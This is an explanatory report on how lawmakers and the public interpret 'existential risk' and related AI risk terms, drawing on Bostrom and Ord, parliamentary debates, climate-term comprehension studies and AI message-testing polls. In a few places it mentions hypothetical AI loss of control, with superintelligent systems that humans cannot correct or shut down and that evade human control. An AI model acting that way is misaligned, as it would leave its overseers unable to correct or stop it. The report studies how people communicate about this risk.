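# How the public and policymakers understand "existential" and other AI risk terms

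## What specialists mean by "existential" and how others use the word

The term "existential risk" comes from academic research, where it means a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. It now appears often in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some scientists and company leaders warn that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could lead to a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In the worst case, they warn, this could kill everyone. Legislators in Britain and the United States have heard that warning, and some repeat it in debates.

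Politicians and journalists also use "existential" for lesser threats. An MP may call a tax rise an existential threat to pubs and mean that many pubs will close. So a lawmaker who hears that AI poses an "existential risk" could take the phrase to mean extinction or something much milder. It is hard to tell how often lawmakers take the milder meaning, because one who dismisses the warning may still have understood it.

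### The specialist definitions

The term goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the Oxford philosopher Bostrom sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk threatens one person, a local population, or all of humankind. Intensity is how badly the outcome affects each member of that group. People can recover from an "endurable" outcome, or at least cope with it, while a "terminal" one kills them or cripples them for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks that could either wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

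This definition depends more on permanence than on the death toll. Bostrom classed a conventional world war and a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not count as existential either. Bostrom added that an endurable risk may still be horrible and unacceptable. But anyone who takes "existential" to mean the highest level of severity will find the scheme strange, since a war could kill tens of millions of people and still not qualify.

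In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted by Convergence Analysis, a research group that has compared the competing versions. Ord then divided the possible catastrophes by the kind of future humanity would be stuck with.

The first of Ord's three kinds of existential catastrophe is a world without humans. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The second is a world without civilisation, which could follow if a large nuclear war left survivors in stone-age conditions and their descendants never rebuilt. The third is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form, for instance because a single fundamentalist religion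 has taken hold permanently. People living under such a tyranny might notice little difference from Bostrom's ten-year Reich, but humanity gets out of the Reich.

Ord deliberately left the thresholds in his definition vague. A catastrophe can be existential even if a remote chance of recovery remains, as long as most of humanity's potential is lost. The definition also covers cases with no visible disaster. If people irrevocably gave up further technological progress, fixing the world roughly as it is, Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe, much as parents who refuse to educate a child do lasting harm without causing immediate suffering. Someone new to the subject would probably not infer this from the words "existential catastrophe" alone.

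Specialists don't keep strictly to these definitions. Convergence Analysis notes that people often say "existential risk" when they are talking only about extinction, and that they confuse the risk with the event. Its example is a paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who gave each pandemic of a certain type a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". They presumably meant an existential catastrophe, since any global pandemic carries at least some risk of extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calls Bostrom's definition idiosyncratic. It argues that the literature more often uses the term for the end of the species, which is how the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk explained it on its website.

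Other definitions differ from Bostrom's in further ways. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a wiki page for AI safety researchers, first describes the scale of the harm, "astronomically large negative consequences for humanity", and then quotes Bostrom. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys a range of candidate definitions that differ on whether to measure the loss in potential or in expected value, and whether to judge it before or after the fact.

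Misunderstanding of "existential risk" is hard to measure because specialists themselves use the term differently. Someone who thinks it means everyone dying is partly wrong by Bostrom's definition, which also includes collapse and dystopia, but is using the term as many specialists do. For AI policy, the more consequential mistake is to think it means a disaster from which humanity would recover.

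Researchers use a separate term, "global catastrophic risk", for a risk of severe worldwide harm that humanity may survive. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a large bibliographic database for documents containing either that term or "existential risk", got 3,437 results, and grouped them by the references they shared. They found that "global catastrophic risk" was used almost exclusively by researchers who study the subject. The search for "existential risk" returned so much unrelated material that the team discarded eight groups of documents as off-topic, including some that used the phrase about a patient's illness. So "existential" has several senses even in scholarly writing.

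### The 2023 statement on extinction

The best-known public warning about AI does not use the word "existential". On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement whose many signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the text: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

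The organisers wanted the statement to be short because, according to a preamble more than twice as long, people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might overcome that difficulty (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). In specialist terms, the statement makes a narrower claim than one about existential risk would, because it leaves out collapse and dystopia. It is also harder to interpret mildly. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may still lead some readers to do so, since humanity has survived every pandemic so far and would survive many kinds of nuclear war.

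Reporters soon replaced "extinction" with "existential". AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) opened with the question of whether AI is "an existential threat to humanity along the lines of nuclear war and pandemics", and only then quoted the sentence about extinction. A specialist could object that this change widens the claim. A general reader might find the new wording weaker, although the words "to humanity" limit how much weaker it seems.

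Lord Goldsmith made the same swap in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, in a debate republished from the official record by Parallel Parliament (2026). He quoted the 2023 sentence, spoke of "an extinction risk to humanity", and a few paragraphs later asked the government to acknowledge "the existential risk of advanced AI". His meaning would have been fairly clear to anyone who had listened from the start, but someone who saw only the later sentence would have had less context for it.

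### The word in everyday and political speech

Dictionary.com chose "existential" as its word of the year for 2019. Its announcement, *Dictionary.com Names "Existential" 2019 Word of the Year* (2019), lists two senses: a literal one, relating to existence, and a philosophical one about human existence and free choice. Searches rose after the presidential candidate Bernie Sanders and the activist Greta Thunberg called climate change an existential threat, and jumped again in June, when Joe Biden applied the phrase to Donald Trump as a danger to American values. The company also cited Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Elizabeth Warren's plan to break up large technology firms an "existential" threat to Facebook, and the existential crisis of Forky, a plastic spork in *Toy Story 4* who doubts his purpose in life. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dictionary.com chooses 'existential' as word of the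 year* (2019) reported that John Kelly, a senior editor at the dictionary, saw in the data a concern with survival "both literally and figuratively".

Dictionary.com has a separate page on the phrase *existential threat*, which it describes as an informal summary and not a formal definition. It gives the core meaning as a threat to "something's very existence", whether that something is a country, a business or an ideology. By this definition, an economic recession could be an existential threat to small business. Bostrom gave recessions, even major global ones, as examples of what is *not* an existential risk. The two accounts don't really conflict, because Bostrom was concerned with humanity's prospects, which can remain intact even when a recession closes a great many small firms. But the dictionary also allows a looser use, for almost anything that seems to be under attack by large forces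 and in need of urgent action, and this use mostly drops the idea of ceasing to exist.

Legislators use the word in all these ways. On 1 July 2025 the Conservative MP Mike Wood said in a debate on pubs, restaurants and hotels that the sector "faces an existential threat" from the government's tax decisions (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He seems to have meant it fairly literally, at least for individual businesses. He said a third of them were running at a loss and that the industry was "being taxed out of existence".

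On 12 May 2025, Lord Black of Brentwood, deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, complained that people use the word "existential" too much, then called the threat to free media and to democracy "genuinely existential". His speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, was about AI companies that train their systems on news articles without paying for them. He evidently added "genuinely" because he expected his listeners to discount "existential" on its own.

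Mark Beall used "existential" in different senses within one short speech on AI and China, given to a U.S. House committee on 25 June 2025. He began by welcoming headlines about America's AI race with China, which he said had partly woken the country up to "the existential challenge in front of us". He then described two races, one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and the other towards superintelligence. In discussing the second, he spoke of "existential risk" and of humanity "against time and our own creation". He insisted that "existential crisis" was no hyperbole, but the harms he went on to list ranged from incurable viruses to emptied bank accounts, which would not threaten humanity's survival. A committee member could have understood the word in one or both senses.

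Some speakers treat "existential" as a matter of degree. In the UK Parliament on 6 January 2026, the minister Michael Shanks described climate change as "the most existential crisis that the planet faces" (Hansard, 2026). In Bostrom's grid a risk is either in the last box or outside it, so one risk can't be more existential than another. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads a campaign on superintelligence for the group ControlAI, also uses the word this way. After complaining about Britain's dependence on foreign AI models, she told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that on a global level "we face a far more existential risk". Her next sentence was about superintelligence as an "existential threat to humanity". Her comparative is ordinary spoken English, so it is very weak evidence of whether she understands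 the technical meaning.

The record of usage therefore shows that "existential" has several current senses, that legislators meet all of them, and that a speaker who says "existential risk" without saying to whom leaves the listener to infer it. This doesn't establish that a given listener misread a given sentence, since context usually makes clear which sense of a word is meant. Transcripts also record what speakers said, not how listeners understood it. The dictionary searches are slightly better evidence because they show readers reacting to the word, but Dictionary.com announced the spikes without figures, and people look words up for many reasons besides not understanding them.

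Correct usage is also weak evidence of what a speaker understands. In a Lords debate on 29 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Strasburger spoke separately of human extinction and of "existential catastrophe", and described a repressive world regime that might last for generations. That is close to the specialist sense, though such a regime would not quite be permanent. But members often have help with such speeches. Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate of 8 January, thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his, so the campaign may have influenced his wording.

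### Misreading, disbelief and inaction

When a warning to a lawmaker about existential risk from AI has no effect, the lawmaker may have misunderstood the term, understood the claim but not believed it, or believed it but still not done what the speaker wanted. A clearer word could help only with misunderstanding. Disbelief calls for evidence or argument, and inaction despite belief usually calls for a proposal that the lawmaker thinks would work.

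Baroness Bennett's speech on 8 January 2026 seems to express disbelief, and nothing in it suggests that vocabulary was the obstacle. She began "from a position of some scepticism", said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI, and cited experts who think today's language models will never reach it. She then turned to a danger she found more pressing, the reliance of AI services on electricity and data cables, and gave the example of a power cut in Berlin that had hit 45,000 households.

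Inaction is easier to see in the debate three weeks later, when Lord Hunt asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Baroness Neville-Jones agreed that humanity could face a catastrophe. She thought a moratorium highly desirable, but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10%, but opposed a one-sided moratorium because North Korea or al-Qaeda might then develop superintelligence first. Calling this "inaction" is slightly unfair, because they turned down one particular request and both wanted other measures, such as reporting duties for companies and research on kill switches.

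Misreading is harder to catch, partly because it can look like successful communication. A lawmaker who takes "existential risk" to mean "very serious problem" may sincerely agree with it and even repeat the phrase in public. Set speeches rarely reveal the misunderstanding, since nobody stops the speaker to ask what the word meant. Ministers' replies are no more revealing. In the January moratorium debate, Baroness Foster urged the government to formally acknowledge "extinction risk". The minister, Baroness Lloyd, responded by discussing safety testing, research on AI that might evade human control, and the work of existing regulators, but did not take up the term. She clearly understood that loss of control was at issue, but the transcript doesn't show whether she doubted the rest or was keeping to an agreed government line.

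A policymaker briefing might reveal that a listener has misunderstood the term. This is a meeting in which someone explains an issue to a lawmaker, an official or a member of staff, often ending with a request. Parliaments produce written briefings too, such as the one the House of Lords Library prepared for the debate of 8 January, but the writer of a document can't see when a reader misunderstands it. In a meeting, if a lawmaker responds to a warning about existential risk by asking about deepfakes or local job losses, the briefer has some reason to suspect a misreading and can ask the lawmaker to put the warning in their own words. Without that step, the briefer can't confirm the suspicion, because the lawmaker may have changed the subject out of doubt about the warning, or because voters at home care more about jobs.

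## Tests of whether the public understands risk terms

Asking a lawmaker to put a warning in their own words is a small comprehension test. Researchers have run larger tests of this kind on climate science terms and weather forecasts, and found that people often misunderstand terms, including some they had rated as easy. No known published test asks the public what "existential risk" means, so we don't know how many people take it to mean "very serious".

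The climate and weather studies show the kinds of mistakes people make with risk words and how much the results depend on how researchers ask the questions, though they can't supply that figure.

### Explaining a term in one's own words

People can react sensibly to a risk they have misunderstood. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many became anxious. The psychiatrist later switched to saying that three to five in every ten patients had such problems, which seemed to worry people less, and only then considered how patients had understood the original warning. Many had expected something to go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. Their anxiety hadn't revealed the mistake, because the risk is worrying on either reading.

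Researchers can catch such mistakes by interviewing people and asking them to explain a term. Bruine de Bruin, Rabinovich and colleagues (2021), in *Public Understanding of Climate Change Terms*, did this with 20 people in the United States, using eight terms from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Each person rated how easy the terms were to understand, from 1 (not easy at all) to 5 (very easy), and explained what the terms meant.

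"Mitigation" got the lowest rating, 2.48. In this field, it means reducing emissions to keep climate change from getting worse. Seven of the 20 could not describe it. Others confused it with mediation, and one spoke of bringing a third party into an argument. Eight of the 20 thought "unprecedented" in the phrase "unprecedented transition" meant "unexpected" or "unknown".

The familiar words are more like "existential". "Adaptation" scored 4.25 and nobody expressed uncertainty about it. Yet two people thought of books made into films, and interviewees often described something that happens in the course of life, whereas the IPCC means deliberate measures, such as protecting islands from floods. An interviewer who had asked only whether people understood the word would have missed these misunderstandings. Questions about familiarity have the same weakness, because someone can recognise a phrase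 and still be wrong about what it means. The USC Schaeffer Center, for example, found that close to 90% of respondents were familiar with "climate change" and only 33% with "climate justice", but this doesn't show how many understood either term correctly.

"Tipping point" may be the most useful comparison. Twelve of the 20 interviewees mentioned a balance tipping, but only eight said that it is hard to change back. Permanence also separates an existential catastrophe from an ordinary one in Bostrom's definition, and it could be just as easy to miss. But interviewees may have known things they left out of their spoken explanations. The same caution applies to "abrupt change", which 18 people correctly described as quick or sudden. Only one described it in terms of climate or weather, but the phrase itself refers to neither.

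Seeing a term in context didn't reliably make it easier to understand. Putting "carbon neutral" in a sentence from IPCC material raised its ease rating from 3.11 to 3.75, but doing the same with "adaptation" lowered its rating from 4.25 to 3.63. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues attributed the drop to long, wordy sentences.

Twenty interviews are enough to discover most of the ways people misread a term. In this study, 88% of the misunderstandings came up by the tenth interview, and no new ones appeared after the seventeenth. But the sample is far too small to show how common each misunderstanding is, and the researchers warn against using their counts to estimate this. *Public understanding of climate change terminology in Germany* (Wege, Bruine de Bruin and Kause, 2024) repeated the exercise with 24 Germans, a sample that is also too small for such estimates.

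In a later experiment, reported in *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding*, Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues (2025) asked 285 people, mostly university students in Germany, to define the same eight terms in writing. About 4% confused "unprecedented" with something like "unplanned" or "unpredictable", compared with 40% in the American interviews. The students were probably better educated than the interviewees. Half of the 285 read a plainer version of the text, but the confusion was equally rare in both halves. The interviews were therefore very weak evidence that 40% of the public misreads "unprecedented".

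The experiment mainly tested whether plainer wording helps. Reinsberg and colleagues randomly gave half the participants the original IPCC sentences and the other half sentences rewritten along the lines the American team had recommended. Two coders who didn't know which version a participant had read marked each definition as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1). The average score was 0.54 with the original wording and 0.66 with the new wording. After correction for testing eight terms at once, only "tipping point" and "carbon dioxide removal" showed a clear improvement. People who read the new version found "adaptation" easier but did not define it significantly better.

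Some of the rewritten sentences more or less contained the answer. One referred to "tipping points where it is too late to stop climate change", so a participant could score well by repeating it. This hardly matters to someone briefing a lawmaker, whose aim is for the listener to leave with the right meaning. But a good score is weaker evidence that the listener would recognise the term on its own next time. The clearer text also did not make people significantly more willing to act sustainably. Those who read it rated their intentions at 5.33 out of 7, compared with 5.18 in the other group.

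### Choosing from a list of meanings

Interviews are slow to run and to code. Multiple-choice questions allow larger samples, but the researcher has to decide in advance which misreadings to offer.

In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues surveyed 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York. They asked whether "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. Under the other two readings, rain is certain and only its location or duration is in doubt.

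About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning. In the European cities, only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was "30% of the time". Many Europeans picked the correct answer as the *least* appropriate of the three, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". The phrase "days like tomorrow" is awkward, so some people may have rejected the wording rather than the idea.

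These respondents mostly understood the number in the forecast but had trouble with what it was a percentage of. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that forecasters always specify this, though they didn't test whether doing so works. Hearing such forecasts for years seems to teach people little. The share of a person's life spent in a country that broadcast them was only weakly correlated with choosing the right answer (a correlation of 0.2).

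The results also depended on the options. In 1980 Murphy and colleagues had put a similar question to 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, and only 3% chose the "time" reading and 3% the "area" reading. The other two options were longer and more careful. One said that there was a 30% chance of rain at any particular point in the forecast area, and the other that there was a 30% chance of rain somewhere in it. Most people chose the second, which was wrong. Murphy's team concluded that people confuse a point with an area, and the other team that they don't know which class of events the percentage refers to. Both could be right, since neither list included all the plausible mistakes. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), however, the psychologist Susan Joslyn reports that many people do interpret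 forecasts in terms of time or area.

A multiple-choice test of "existential risk" could similarly overstate how well the public understands the term. If the options were "a threat of human extinction" and "a very serious problem", some people who would never have thought of extinction on their own might choose it because it looks like the answer a researcher wants.

Gigerenzer and colleagues partly guarded against this by also asking people to explain the forecast in their own words. The explanations included readings the researchers hadn't offered, such as that three out of ten meteorologists expect rain. But many people just restated the forecast as "a 3 in 10 chance", which fits any of the readings. Others felt they knew what the forecast meant but could not explain it. A 74-year-old New Yorker compared it to pornography: "you can't define it, but you know it when you see it."

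The misreadings made little difference to what people said they would do. On average, those who understood the forecast would take an umbrella on an hour's errand once the chance of rain reached about 56%. The figure was about 54% for those who chose "time" and about 51% for those who chose "region". Misreading "existential" could matter much more, because its two meanings call for different policies, but this is a guess, since no one has measured it.

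### Deciding which cases count

Someone who can't define a term may still be able to say what it applies to. In a sorting test, people therefore look at a set of cases or features and pick the ones that fit the term.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used a version of this method for words about the mind. The researchers gave people definitions and asked which capacities something must have to count as, for example, conscious. Only around half of respondents thought that consciousness or sentience required subjective experience, although philosophers of mind usually treat it as central. The researchers suggest that people may have a different concept from the philosophers, that the definitions may have been unclear, or that respondents may not have read them closely. We can't tell which explanation is right from the sorting alone, so the method works best when people are also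 asked why they put a case where they did.

The method would suit "existential risk" because the specialist definition classifies some cases in surprising ways. A researcher could ask people which of these count as existential: a war that kills tens of millions, a tyranny that lasts ten years, a tyranny that never ends, and the death of everyone. Bostrom would count only the last two. Someone who included the war but not the permanent tyranny would seem to be judging by the number of deaths, and someone who included all four might take the word to mean "extremely bad". Adding the closure of most of a country's pubs would show whether people also accept the everyday sense, in which the threat can be to something other than humanity. The list would still give people hints, since a respondent who sees two tyrannies of different lengths may guess that length matters.

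### Turning words into numbers

Warnings about catastrophe often include verbal probabilities, which are words such as "unlikely" used in place of numbers. These are the easiest risk terms to test when the writer has defined their ranges in advance, as the IPCC does. In its reports, "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%, and "very likely" means one above 90%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 13 sentences based on an IPCC report to 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the word in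 every sentence. The table below compares the median estimates of people who saw numbers in the sentences with those of people who did not, whether or not they had access to the definitions.

| Term | Intended probability | Median without numbers in the sentence | Median with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
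| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The IPCC uses "very unlikely" to mean a chance of less than one in ten, but when the sentence gave no numbers, the median reader put it at one in three, the same as for "unlikely". Printing the range in the sentence lowered the median to 17%, though at least half of these readers still gave estimates above the 10% limit they had just seen. Across all the terms, adding numbers to the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the intended range from 53% to 41%.

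The 33% may partly reflect how Budescu and colleagues built the test. They averaged each person's answers to three sentences, one of which was a double negative, saying it was very unlikely that heatwaves and other extremes "will not continue" to become more frequent. Someone who answered 5% to the two simpler sentences but misread the double negative and answered 95% would average 35%. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

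Arithmetic also explains some of the drift towards the middle. The intended range for "very unlikely" starts at zero, so any estimate outside it must be too high. But careless answers alone would not easily produce a median more than three times the range's upper limit.

The test asked what the authors meant, so readers who thought the authors were wrong could still answer correctly. This separated misreading from disbelief fairly well. Budescu and colleagues also measured people's attitudes to climate change and found no consistent relation between those attitudes and how people read the terms.

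Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a much larger follow-up with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers beside the words helped again, even though the comparison group had the table of definitions. Readers apparently benefit less from a definition at the back of a document than from one next to the word.

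Budescu also proposes changing the definitions to fit the readers. The researchers based new ranges on Americans' everyday use of the terms and checked them against the British and Australian responses. About 40% of answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Specialists in existential risk could respond to a misreading similarly, by choosing a word whose ordinary meaning matches what they mean.

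Adding a number to a risk statement clarifies only the probability. Budescu and colleagues point out in their first study that readers may also disagree about the event, for instance about how much an ocean current must change before the change is "large" and "abrupt". "An existential catastrophe is unlikely this century" is unclear about both the probability and the event. If a percentage were added after "unlikely", a reader who takes "existential" to mean "very serious" would still misunderstand what kind of catastrophe is meant.

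### Whether anyone has tested "existential"

Surveys about AI have come close to testing whether people understand these terms, but have not quite done so. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, taken before and after the event. It measured how large people thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority they thought it deserved. A person could express these views while misunderstanding the term.

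Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has tested "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" as names for a field. About 2,100 American adults saw the names of several fields and movements, descriptions of them, or both, and rated how much they liked them. Most of the names got more neutral ratings when they appeared without a description. The researchers suggest that people may not have known what the names meant. This is plausible, but the ratings are only indirect evidence of understanding, since someone who confidently took "existential" to mean "very serious" would have had no reason to be neutral. The two risk names also came with the same description, so the study couldn't show whether people tell them apart.

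In another Rethink Priorities study, *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause "the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years. They estimated that 58% of the British public would name climate change and 9% would name AI. The word "existential" appears in the report's title but not in the question. The answers also don't show what people understood by extinction, because everyone was told to name three causes, even those who thought extinction almost impossible.

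The evidence on whether the public understands "superintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) is at best suggestive. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* gives the American public's median forecasts for three milestones, which the survey did not define. People expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Specialists often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing, but the three-year gap suggests that many respondents did not. The matching forecasts for human-level AI and superintelligence could mean that people don't distinguish them, or that they expect one to follow the other almost at once. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* also covers AGI and superintelligence, but it reports attitudes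 rather than testing understanding.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) asked people to define "AI" itself. The second most common kind of definition among the American public, given by 81 people, described something like a human companion that can hold a conversation or offer emotional support. People with extensive preparation in the field were more likely to talk about models and training. Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot companion may understand the word "extinction" and still be baffled by a warning that AI could cause human extinction.

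Searches found no published measurement of how often the public misreads "existential", although a small or recent one may exist. Dictionary entries and parliamentary debates suggest that misreading is likely but don't show how common it is.

The climate and weather studies make it more plausible that the problem is real, but they apply only in part. The interviews show that people confidently give a familiar word its everyday meaning, which could easily happen with "existential". The rain study shows that people fill in whatever a phrase leaves out, and "existential risk" leaves out whose existence is at stake. None of the percentages transfer, because forecasters never mention what the 30% refers to, while people giving speeches on existential risk from AI will often mention humanity or extinction within a few sentences. Legislators are also a different audience. They may be better educated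 than the average interviewee, which the German experiment suggests would reduce mistakes, but at work they also hear "existential threat" applied to pubs and newspapers.

The results about definitions probably apply best to AI risk terms, because they depend less on the particular word. In both the probability studies and the German experiment, readers understood more when the sentence itself included the explanation, though many still got it wrong.

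### Understanding extinction and treating it as a matter of size

Even a perfect comprehension test would leave some responses hard to interpret. A person may know that extinction means nobody survives and still respond to it as comparable to other very big disasters. In conversation, this can sound just like a misunderstanding of the word "existential".

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how 2,507 people judge human extinction, using samples of the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought that extinction needs to be prevented, but they did not think it would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wipes out humanity and allows it to recover.

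People who understand what extinction is can still disagree about whether it is "uniquely bad." One catastrophe might kill 99% of people, after which the survivors rebuild, and another might kill everyone. Someone who counts deaths will think the second is slightly worse, because most of the harm has already happened in the first. Someone who thinks like Bostrom or Ord will see a bigger difference between 99% and 100% than between no deaths and 99%, because only the second catastrophe ends humanity's future.

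Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus more on the immediate death and suffering than on the long-term consequences. But people did find extinction uniquely bad when it meant giving up a utopian future. This supports the idea that many people treat extinction as a matter of size, and it suggests that vocabulary is often not the cause. The prospect of a utopia changed how much people thought humanity stood to lose, but not the meaning of "extinction".

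The more common answer shouldn't be scored as a mistake, because whether the loss of future generations is worse than the deaths of people alive now is a moral question. A person can understand every word and still reject the specialists' answer. The questions also referred to extinction directly, so the results don't show how people would respond to the phrase "existential risk".

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of people who disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction said other priorities were more important, and climate change came up particularly often. This answer is hard to interpret, because some of them may have thought extinction from AI too unlikely to worry about, while others may have weighed it as one large harm among several. Few are likely to have misunderstood "extinction", since the word is hard to mistake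 for a milder harm.

When a lawmaker compares existential risk to a bad pandemic, a briefer could ask two questions to find out why. The first is whether anyone would survive the kind of event the lawmaker has in mind, or be able to rebuild after it. If the answer is yes, the lawmaker has probably misread the term. If it is no, the briefer can ask how much worse that event would be than a disaster from which humanity recovers. A lawmaker who says "a bit worse" has understood the warning but disagrees with specialists about what is at stake.

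## Polls and message tests that vary how AI risk is worded

Most research on the wording of AI warnings measures how people react without checking what they take the words to mean. Campaigners test which messages people find compelling, and pollsters ask how likely or worrying people think a risk is. When one wording gets a stronger response than another, these studies rarely show whether misreading, disbelief or other priorities explain the difference.

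### Ranking messages against each other

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). The team came from the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

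They used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and each message appeared roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample.

MaxDiff forces people to choose between warnings, which rating scales don't. Someone rating 18 warnings from 1 to 5 may give nearly all of them a 4, and some people rate everything higher than others do.

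The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Here are some invented answers from one respondent:

| Message | Times shown | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 3 | 2 | 0 | (2 − 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
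| Inequality | 3 | 1 | 1 | (1 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0 |
| Existential risk | 4 | 1 | 2 | (1 − 2) ÷ 4 = −0.25 |

In the test, messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score overall.

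The paper's abstract ranks existential risk last "across all demographics", but its body ranks it last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. That age group would contain only about 120 people if the sample matched the American population, so its ranking may be partly due to chance.

A message can have an effect and still get a low MaxDiff score, because the scores are relative. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the pluses and minuses cancel out over the whole test. Some of the 18 messages would almost certainly have scored below zero whether all of them or none of them had made people want to ring their representative. The ranking also depends on which messages are tested together, so existential risk might have come top against weaker messages.

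The test doesn't measure comprehension either, because people may rank an "existential" warning last whether or not they understand the word. Someone who takes it to mean "very serious" may find the warning vague, while someone who knows what it means may think extinction is unlikely or be more concerned about their own job, which seems to be in danger now.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer other explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The team acknowledges that it lacks direct experimental evidence that these theories apply to AI. The middling score for weapons of mass destruction is hard to reconcile with the first explanation, since those messages presumably reminded people of death too. The researchers suspect that worries about global security raised that score.

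Each theme had only three messages, so its average also depends on the particular messages the team wrote. One mental health message, about an AI that was "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the average was about zero.

It is also unclear whether the winning messages would lead people to act. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected politics with the danger to their own job, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

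### Asking people what could end humanity

Some surveys avoid suggesting AI to respondents at all. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of AI risk, asks American adults to list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if their list includes AI, robots or computers, but "technology" is too general to count. Otto, who reports the results for the Observatory, gives these shares of people who were aware:

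| Survey | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| Latest | 24% |

The surveys used samples of about 300 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Otto calls the method rough because some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. Otto doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself, but the upward trend is more reliable. With samples of this size, the rise from 7% to 24% is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the step from 12% to 15% easily could be. A change in who uses Prolific could still account for some of the overall rise.

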